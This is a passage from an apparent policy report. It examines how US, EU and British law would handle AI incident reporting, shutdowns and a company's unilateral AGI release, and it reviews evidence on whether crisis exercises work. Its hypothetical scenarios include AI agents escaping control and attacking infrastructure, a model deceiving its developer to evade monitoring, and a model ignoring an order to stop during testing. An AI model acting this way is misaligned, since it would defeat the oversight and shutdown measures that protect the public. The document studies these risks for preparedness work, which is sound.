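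The 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency fall short of that number. But serious injuries count as much as deaths, so 25 of them would bring the total to 51. The attack case, with about forty dead, would need only about 11 serious injuries, and crashes across a city would probably injure more people than that. A company's lawyer could still argue that the crashes, the failed pumps and the power cuts were separate incidents.

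Most reporting doesn't depend on this threshold. A developer must report any "critical safety incident", and the laws list four kinds. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights each qualify if they cause a single death or injury. The third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, does depend on the threshold of 50. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

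Whether the developer has to report the attack may therefore depend on who is behind it, which nobody knows on the first night.

| Who is behind the attack | Does the developer have to report it? | Are 26 deaths enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the agents escaped control | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, and so would one injury be |
| An attacker who stole the model's weights | Yes, as unauthorised access | Yes, and so would one injury be |
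| An attacker who launched the agents and left them to run | Yes, if a catastrophic risk has materialised | Only with 25 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage |
| An attacker who directed every step through an ordinary customer account | Probably not | No, and 100 deaths might not be either |

The last row looks like an unintended gap. A closely supervised cyberattack is neither a loss of control nor an attack "with no meaningful human oversight", so it seems to fit none of the four kinds.

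Lawyers could also dispute the third row, because the text allows two readings. It could require only a risk of more than 50 casualties, which materialised when 26 people died, or it could require more than 50 actual casualties. The California Legislature also left "loss of control" undefined, so it is unclear whether the term covers a criminal who launches agents and then loses track of them.

European law sets a lower threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one death, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets no number and defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include loss of life or disruption to water, energy or transport. Officials in RAND's European exercises lacked an agreed threshold for a national crisis,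 and neither law provides one, because the EU's definition covers what companies must report and the British definition leaves the judgment to ministers.

### Who must report, and by when

Suppose the developer learns at 8 p.m. on the day of the attack, while it is still under way, that the agents run on its model and that nobody seems to be directing them.

| Time limit | Who must hear from the developer | Rule | Condition |
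|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | The EU's AI Office | EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE, from January 2027 | Any critical safety incident |
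| 10 days | The EU's AI Office | EU Code of Practice | A death |
| 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Any critical safety incident |

The EU published the voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act itself, even if they have not signed the Code. Both European rows assume that the company offers the model in the EU. A developer might argue that deaths in Los Angeles alone do not concern the AI Office, but in the attack case other countries also report incidents.

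New York's deadline is also stricter than California's because it can start earlier. According to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly may also start the clock late. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes such differences between states as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to pass a single federal law.

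Most of the companies involved in the attack do not have to report it under either state law. Both laws require reports only from frontier developers, not from the vehicle companies, the water utility or anyone who built the agents from a smaller model. Once its detailed rules take effect, the 2022 federal law will require infrastructure companies to report to CISA within 72 hours.

A report may also reach the wrong people. In the first 24 hours, the developer could satisfy SB 53 by telling the Los Angeles police. California's Office of Emergency Services "may" pass later reports to the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security, but it has no deadline. The players in Robot Insurgency had to advise a president within hours, so a report that stayed with the state would not have helped them.

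Penalties are modest. In California, a large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) faces up to $1 million for each violation. New York raises the limit to $3 million after the first violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but neither state's civil penalty applies to them if they don't. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. The criticism is fair in the attack case, because the developer may be the only one who knows that its model is involved.

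### Who may switch off a model or a data centre

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official order a shutdown. In Los Angeles, officials could legally act fastest against the cars, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles can immediately suspend a company's permit to run driverless vehicles. It did this to the taxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian.

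The legal basis for shutting down a data centre is less clear. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes of a state of emergency and allows the governor to commandeer private property. A governor could try to use the Act to take over a data centre in the state and cut its power, but the owner might argue that commandeering means using property in the response, not switching it off.

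The FBI might be able to get a warrant to remove the attacking programs from American computers. In 2021 it obtained one to delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned email servers that hackers had broken into. A judge would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, and a program acting for nobody cannot commit one. This would probably not stop the FBI on the first night, because investigators would still have good reason to suspect a human attacker. The case for a warrant would be weaker a week later, once they knew that nobody was directing the programs.

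Attribution matters even more for the president's powers. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president may close or take over facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers the internet. If China were responsible, the president could at least claim a threat of war, but not if the agents were acting alone. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 similarly requires an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A president's lawyers would therefore want fast attribution as much as the players in Robot Insurgency did, because they would need it to determine which responses were legal.

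British ministers would be in a stronger position. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they can make emergency regulations when an emergency has occurred or is about to, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations can prohibit activities and allow the confiscation or destruction of property, regardless of who caused the emergency. They must be proportionate, and they lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. A minister could therefore order a British data centre to shut down that night. But nobody knows how a court would treat such an order, and the government chose to pass new legislation for COVID-19 rather than use the Act.

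The European Commission can act against a model but has no general power to switch off data centres, which remains a matter for national emergency law. No government can lawfully order machines in another country to be shut down, so an uncooperative host country could leave the agents running.

### Who could delay the Monday release

If the company in the deployment case is Californian, SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so posting one at 9 a.m. on Monday would be in time. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part in the company's risk assessments. The company may lawfully report that they took no part, unless it has promised outside tests in its own published safety framework. If it breaks such a promise, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but nobody can make it delay the release.

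The failed stop test in the worked schedule would not change this. Nobody was hurt, and ignoring an order to stop is not the same as deceiving the developer. The law excludes such behaviour anyway if the test was designed to provoke it. The company therefore has nothing to report as a critical safety incident.

The company's public summary is a bigger legal problem, because in it the company claims that engineers can shut the system down at any time. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general could sue for a penalty, and might also argue that the breach was unfair competition, for which a court can issue an injunction. Even then, a judge might only order the company to correct the summary.

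SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include the press, so the engineer who is willing to talk to a reporter would be taking a risk.

New York comes closer to requiring permission. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration that the developer must renew every two years, and officials do not examine the model. A company that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The statement must name three people whom officials can contact, which would help them reach the company outside office hours.

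An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further and would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but negotiated amendments, and the New York Legislature replaced it before it took effect. To enforce the ban over a weekend, officials would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable while the company held nearly all the evidence.

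#### The European Commission

The Commission has the clearest power over releases. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. It can also demand documents and test a model itself. The company should have told the Commission about the system long before Friday, because a provider has two weeks to report that a model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

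The Commission may find it hard to use these powers within 64 hours. The Act borrows its procedure from EU product law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission can skip this step when health, safety or another protected interest makes the matter urgent. Its lawyers could cite the failed stop test as evidence of urgency, if they knew of it. The company's lawyers could answer that nobody has been harmed and that the Commission has not evaluated the system. They might add that a model cannot be withdrawn from a market it has not entered. Even if the Commission won these arguments, customers outside the EU could still get the system on Monday.

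#### The president

An American precedent dates from 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the letter cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

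The government was therefore able to stop a leading model within hours, on a Friday evening, without a new law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export control authorities of this kind. But the company's compliance does not show that the order was lawful. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, so its legal basis is hard to assess. One disputed question is whether a foreign customer who uses a model on an American server receives an export. The Commerce Department's earlier guidance on cloud computing generally did not treat such use of software as an export of the software itself.

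Another limit of export controls, which Anthropic's response obscured, is that they restrict only foreigners' access. A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could receive the same letter and still release its system to American citizens days later.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might order so much of the company's computing capacity that little remained for customers. Supporters would call this an allocation of facilities. Opponents would say that Congress meant the Act to speed up production, not to ban a product, and would point to its restrictions on controlling civilian markets. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so lawyers would first have to check that the power was still in force.

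IEEPA looks weaker still. The company is American, so the president would have to identify a foreign threat, such as hostile states buying access. The law also exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Lawyers would argue about whether an AI model's answers, or its weights, are informational materials too. If the company planned to publish the weights, it could also claim that a ban violated its freedom of speech.

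#### A court, or nobody

A judge can issue a temporary order over a weekend, but someone has to bring a claim and show that serious harm is likely and imminent. In the deployment case, the best evidence of danger is inside the company. The RAISE Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The injunctions that SB 53 allows are for protecting employees from retaliation.

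British ministers would have more difficulty in the AGI deployment case than in the attack case. They would have to believe that an emergency was about to occur, and a company's claim to have built AGI is weak evidence of that.

| Who might act | Power | How settled it is | What an order would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California or New York officials | Penalties after a violation | Settled: no power to delay a release | Nothing before Monday |
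| European Commission | AI Act | The power is settled, its use within 64 hours is not | Customers in the EU |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Used in June 2026, legal basis disputed | Foreign customers and foreign staff |
| US president | Defense Production Act or IEEPA | Disputed | Computing capacity, or dealings with foreigners |
| A court | Temporary injunction | Settled in principle, but needs a claim and evidence | Whoever the order names |
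| British ministers | Civil Contingencies Act | Doubtful without evidence of danger | Activity in Britain |

No American official has undisputed power to stop the company from offering the system to American customers on Monday. A threatening letter might still be enough, because few companies want to defy the government that buys their products and regulates their investors.

### Use inside the company

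An order against the release would not stop the company's own staff from using the system. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the transparency report requirement does not cover internal use. A large developer still has to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It must send officials a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the company specifies in California and the office must agree to in New York. On the three-month schedule, a company could use the new system for most of a quarter before the state learned about it.

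European lawyers can argue either way about whether the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act's obligations mostly begin when a company places a model on the market, and its preamble exempts some models used purely for internal processes. But the same passage says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The Commerce Department's letter reached further into a company than any of these laws, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar letter in the deployment case might do harm. If half of the engineers who understood the failed stop test were foreign, the letter would bar them from the system on the weekend when the government most needed someone to explain the failure.

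### What the voluntary arrangements add

The White House also has two voluntary arrangements for companies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary, so the company in the deployment case could skip the examination without breaking any rule. The government had not published the framework for these reviews by September, when a coalition letter from ARI (2026) asked the president to release it.

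The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord has four layers:

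- controls on what models can do during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both.

If the company in the deployment case had signed the accord, its release would conflict with the third layer, since only its own staff tested the system. The accord would also cover the system while it remained inside the company. But it sets no waiting period, and nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire an undemanding auditor.

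The accord may have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has long treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. It could argue that a signatory that released an unaudited system had misled its customers, but only after Monday. The company would reply that it had made a commitment to the president and promised consumers nothing.

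In the attack case, the accord adds little. Good controls might prevent a developer's agents from attacking anyone, but the published descriptions mention no duty to tell the government when those controls fail. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord leaves room to turn the measures into law later. A separate order the same day directed officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. A common definition would make it harder for a company to choose its own when it announces a breakthrough, but it would not give anyone the power to respond.

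### Proposals for closing the gaps

RAND's report on loss-of-control emergencies and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* both propose ways to fill these gaps. The second comes from the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. It summarises a closed session in London in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, and lists ideas that had notable support, though not necessarily unanimous agreement.

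Both reports recommend that officials decide beforehand what counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. The Future Society recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, named leaders and the necessary resources. In the attack case, such a law could let American officials isolate a data centre without having to attribute the attack to a foreigner.

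A threshold based on deaths would not cover the deployment case, in which no one dies. Legislators would need a second trigger based on the system and how the company has tested it. They could, for example, require a 72-hour pause when a developer claims a major advance and no outside body has examined the model. A company could avoid this trigger by making no claim, so the law would also have to refer to test results or computing power.

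The reports also recommend that governments be told about danger earlier. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting of risks as well as incidents, which might cover the failed stop test. The Future Society would require reports of severe incidents but keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. It also wants regulators to have confidential access to records of internal use and pre-release tests. It claims that no external documentation rules cover internal use. This is too strong for California, where SB 53 requires the summaries, though they contain much less than the records themselves.

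Information helps only if the recipient can act on it. According to The Future Society, AI safety institutes have technical experts but no enforcement powers, and the regulators with those powers lack the experts. The institutes depend on access that companies give voluntarily and might withdraw if the institutes also punished them. The report therefore proposes that institutes advise and regulators enforce. In the deployment case, the safety institute's engineers could examine the system over the weekend and a separate regulator could decide on the order.

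Under some measures, the companies would act first. The Athens participants discussed circuit breakers that would automatically stop a system when it passed a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when share prices fall too fast. In the attack case, a breaker would work faster than any minister if the agents still ran on the developer's servers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

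#### Cost, false alarms and misuse

Some participants in London wanted to add rules only as real incidents showed they were needed. They considered precautionary rules burdensome and speculative, and expected opponents to call them "overreach". Cost is a serious objection to long reviews of every model, especially for small companies. It is a weaker objection to a three-day pause that applies only to the largest developers. However, three days is too short for the two-week examination in the worked schedule.

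False alarms would be common if real emergencies were rare. Suppose developers report 500 incidents a year, one of which is the start of a real emergency. A trigger that catches almost every real emergency but also fires for 2% of the other incidents would produce about ten false alarms for each real one. If every alarm shut down a data centre, ministers would soon stop trusting the trigger. If an alarm only gave government engineers immediate access to the system, ten mistakes a year would be tolerable, and officials could save shutdowns for cases the engineers had confirmed. Under wider reporting duties, companies that fear punishment may also hide incidents or send in useless paperwork.

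The hardest objection to answer is that a government could misuse emergency powers. If it can stop a release within hours, it can also use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. Anthropic said after the June directive that it had received no detailed written support for the government's concerns, which involved a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But the company still wanted governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

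Full transparency may be impossible on the first night, because publishing a flaw would help attackers exploit it. A law could require officials to show the evidence to a judge in private within three days and publish it once the company had fixed the flaw. The order would lapse automatically if the judge was not convinced. The British limits of seven and 30 days offer a model for the expiry dates. The judge would need independent technical advice to do more than choose between the government's engineers and the company's.

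## Controlled studies of whether exercises work

A careful lawyer could find most of the gaps in California's SB 53 by reading it, so to learn what an exercise adds, researchers have to compare people who took part with similar people who did something else, such as reading about the same crisis. They have done this with nurses, students and players of nuclear crisis games, but apparently not with officials rehearsing AI policy. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to support experimental games on how AI affects decisions in a crisis. It gives the example of a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command, but concedes that this exercise was not specifically experimental.

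### Confidence and skill

Much of the research comes from health services. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, about three quarters of them American. Participants generally knew more about emergency procedures afterwards and felt more competent and confident. Few of the studies checked whether the gains lasted or helped in a real emergency. The question was still little studied, according to Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*. Ten of the 15 studies they reviewed each described a single exercise, and many of the lessons were the designers' own reflections.

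People can gain confidence without gaining knowledge. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-hour session for trainee emergency doctors in New Jersey. The doctors' confidence in handling a mass-casualty incident rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their average score on a test of disaster medicine went from 63% to 64%. All who answered the final survey agreed that a tabletop exercise was an effective way to teach. The test had only eight questions, and 22 doctors took it before the session but only 13 afterwards, so the study could have missed a modest gain in knowledge. A longer or more focused course may teach more. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Chemical-Mass Casualty Incident Response Education Module (C-MCIREM)*, 25 people raised their average test score from 42 to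 78. Neither study had a control group.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy*, combined 18 controlled studies, eight of them randomised. On average, training raised scores by 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.77), which would put the average trained participant ahead of about 87% of the control group. But the programmes included lectures, online courses and a game as well as a few tabletop exercises, and in 14 of the 18 studies the participants were students. Only two of the eight randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Lee and Kim conclude that training improved practical skills most, but they count only one study that tested skills separately.

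*Korean Triage and Acuity Scale education using role-playing* provides more direct evidence about skills. It compared 39 people who used role-play to learn how to sort patients by urgency with 39 who did not. The role-play group's average performance score rose from 2.9 to 5.3, and the other group's rose from 3.2 to 4.3. The role-play group did clearly better with patients in the second most urgent category, but the study found no advantage with those who needed resuscitation.

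Tabletop exercises may also make other teaching more effective. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* reports that lectures improved preparedness more when combined with a tabletop exercise. Some gains last at least a few months. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a randomised trial of 100 nurses in Taiwan, in which those who took a two-day course were still better prepared up to 12 weeks later.

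These results apply only partly to AI exercises. An examiner can tell whether a nurse has put a patient in the right category, but experts may disagree about whether a minister should have stopped a release. They could more easily agree on whether she knew which law allowed her to stop it.

### Two months before the Manchester bombing

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise attended mainly by commanders. In the second, Socrates, held a week later, ambulance and hospital staff worked through an imaginary attack on Manchester airport in real time, with 187 imaginary casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

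Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Of 18 measures, the two groups clearly differed only in how they rated their own training, which averaged 3.61 among those who had taken part and 3.06 among those who had not. They rated their performance about the same (4.06 against 3.94).

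The similar ratings do not show that the exercises failed. People are poor judges of their own performance, and some staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended and could tell them what to do. Any such help would have made the comparison group look better.

The interviews provide more specific evidence. On the night of the bombing, the health service used a new, unfinished plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Both exercises had tested the plan, and one interviewee said managers would not have used it that night without the results of Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to theatre. This evidence consists mostly of what participants remembered and believed, although Skryabina and colleagues call it objective. Hospital records could have shown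 how quickly patients reached surgery.

Only two of the five people who had attended Elsa alone said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 19 of the 20 who had attended Socrates alone. The numbers are tiny and the exercises were for different kinds of staff, but it makes sense that practising a task helps more than talking about it. Socrates let staff practise fairly cheaply with Emergo Train, a system in which symbols on boards stand for patients. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that such simulations can teach many of the same things as full-scale drills. In the attack case, a similar board could represent the city's driverless cars, with an official trying to get each company to stop its fleet.

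Participants may also learn as much from the debrief as from the simulated crisis. *Debriefs* cites a meta-analysis in which well-run debriefs improved team effectiveness by about 25%. Teams can hold a debrief after ordinary work, so anyone testing an exercise should compare it with another activity that also includes a debrief.

### Whether role-play predicts decisions

Role-play has done well in tests of one narrow kind of forecasting, predicting how the parties to a dispute will behave, although organisers often say that their exercises are not forecasts.

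Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, including labour, commercial and civil disputes according to Knowledge at Wharton, and asked them to pick the most likely decision from a list. Some used their own judgment. Another group was made up of 21 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically. In the third method, simulated interaction, students acted out the dispute as the parties involved, and Green counted their decision as a forecast. The first column of results below covers the five conflicts in which the parties interacted, as reported in *Role Play Works*. The second comes from *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004).

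| Method | Correct in five conflicts | Correct in eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 27% | 32% (357 forecasts) |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% (102 forecasts) |
| Simulated interaction | 61% | 62% (105 forecasts) |

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, points out that the game theorists did no better than chance in the five conflicts. Green suspected that the choice of conflicts might have put them at a disadvantage, so he added three of a type that game theorists preferred, but the result hardly changed. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports that role-play also did better in an earlier set of tests: role-players were right in 56% of 143 predictions about five situations, while experts using unaided judgment were right in 16% of 172.

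Armstrong argues that biases in Green's first study favoured the game theorists, and that the true advantage of role-play is probably larger. But he worked with Green on this research, so a replication by someone with no stake in role-play would be more convincing. The 105 simulated forecasts also concern only eight disputes, so the result might not hold for others. The students in the simulations discussed the problem together, so some of their advantage may come from discussion. Forecasters who did no acting, but thought of similar past conflicts and judged by how those had ended, also did fairly well, with 45% of their forecasts correct.

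In Green's first study, role-players did worse than game theorists on only one conflict, in which a drug company had to decide whether to keep selling a dangerous antibiotic. That conflict is more like a company deciding to deploy AGI alone than a strike is. The result may be luck, but an organiser shouldn't assume that players will correctly predict what a company's directors would do.

Green's results also support some AI exercises more than others. In *Intelligence Rising*, companies and governments bargain with one another, as the parties did in Green's simulations. In RAND's Day After exercises, everyone advises the same president, so nobody acts out the other side's response. Green also gave participants a short list of possible decisions for a dispute that had already ended, whereas nobody can yet write a reliable list of decisions for the first company to release AGI.

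### Games with a control group

Reddie (2024) lists several reasons why it is hard to learn from ordinary wargames. The games are difficult to replicate, the players are rarely a representative sample, and referees and sponsors can bias the results. Organisers often collect data only incidentally, and many don't share their data or designs.

In an experimental wargame, organisers write versions of a scenario that differ in one fact and assign teams to them at random. With enough teams, other differences between the players roughly cancel out. If teams given different versions then make different decisions, the changed fact is probably the cause.

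Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran such a game with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some that the neighbour could probably disable theirs, and others both or neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

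| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We can disable their system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| They can disable ours | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

The players who could strike the other side's system took the most risks, and many on the vulnerable teams said that their weakness made them more cautious. Many scholars had instead predicted that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would use them early. Some teams' caution was dangerous, because they let junior commanders launch a retaliation or planned to automate it.

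If the teams were divided about equally, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine could disable the neighbour's system. If that ability made no difference, the chance of all nine having it would be about one in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less certain because it is a difference of about three teams.

Random assignment shows what changed these players' decisions, but not how often a real cabinet would decide the same way. Schneider and colleagues left out referees and opponents so that every team faced the same situation. Players therefore never saw how the neighbour would respond to an attack. The organisers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically effective. If it had made no difference, they could have concluded that a weaker one would not either. Because it did make a difference, the result doesn't show whether a weaker one would.

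Some players also ignored what they had been told. In the second scenario, about 30% of the teams without a way into the neighbour's system still included an attack on it in their plans. Players in an AI exercise might do the same, for example by continuing to blame China after being briefed that nobody controls the agents. Organisers should ask players what they believe as well as what they would do.

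RAND could use the same method in Robot Insurgency. By randomly choosing which groups begin with fast attribution, it could test whether faster attribution changes what players advise, though it would need far more than four runs.

The format of an experiment can affect its result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used an experimental wargame called SIGNAL and a survey experiment to study nuclear weapons tailored for limited use, and compared the results. These weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Nobody knows which is closer to a real crisis. An organiser who replaced a game with a questionnaire to save money might get a different answer.

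### Language models as players

Schneider and colleagues needed two years to run their games. Language models can play many more in far less time, but they can replace human players only if they decide as people would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tested this by giving models and human experts the same two-move wargame about an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, they differed in systematic ways that depended on the model.

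The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or just for the team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly engaged with one another. The models failed to reproduce the influence of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Telling a model to play former officials and then analysts would therefore teach an organiser little about whether the two groups decide differently.

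Later models may imitate people better, but researchers would need new games with human players to find out. Results also vary between studies that use only models. League and Dawson, who ran the border-dispute game published by War on the Rocks, expected escalation because of earlier research, but their AI players at first avoided war.

A model can also act as game master, presenting the scenario and deciding the outcome of each move. Hogan and Brennan (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe software in which people or models can take over any stage of a game, from writing the scenario to the final analysis. They demonstrated it on a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, which shows that such a game can run but not that its rulings are sound. For now, models seem most useful for testing a scenario before officials play it. If teams of models interpret an inject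 differently, the organiser can rewrite it.

### How a vivid scenario changes estimates

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978).

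Detail can have a similar effect. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break. The second estimate should not have been higher, because every future with both events includes a break. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story more believable even though it was less probable.

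AI scenarios are usually long stories. Suppose an adviser thinks each step in this version of the attack case has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A criminal launches AI agents to attack companies | 70% |
| He loses track of them | 49% |
| They get into the vehicle companies' systems | 34% |
| They also stop the water pumps | 24% |
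| At least 25 people die before anyone stops them | 17% |

Every step is likely, but the whole story has only about a 17% chance of happening. Someone who hears it told well may think the chance is closer to 70%. The overall chance of an AI attack killing 25 people is higher than 17%, because it could happen in other ways. For example, a foreign government might launch the agents, or the attack might hit hospitals instead of cars. A detailed scenario can make people overestimate one route and forget the others.

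Working through scenarios can also lead experts to overestimate probabilities. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they considered each possibility in more detail, they gave it a higher probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who were open to competing views, although they were otherwise the better forecasters.

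Working through contrasting scenarios can reduce the bias that a single scenario creates. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) found that explaining why an outcome might happen made people expect it more, but that this effect shrank when they also explained a plausible alternative. Tetlock's result suggests that this approach has a limit, because an expert who works through five futures may overestimate the probability of all five. Organisers can guard against this by making participants' probabilities add up to 100%, with a share reserved for outcomes that nobody has described. A later forecasting tournament gave some participants scenario training that encouraged them to imagine more possibilities and warned them about predicting too much change and about probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

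The distortion does harm if a minister spends a morning on an exercise about a runaway AI attack and then moves money to that threat from a more probable one.

### A trial of the deployment exercise

A trial of an AI governance exercise should test whether the exercise prepares officials better than reading and discussion would. The design below uses the scenario in which a company deploys AGI alone.

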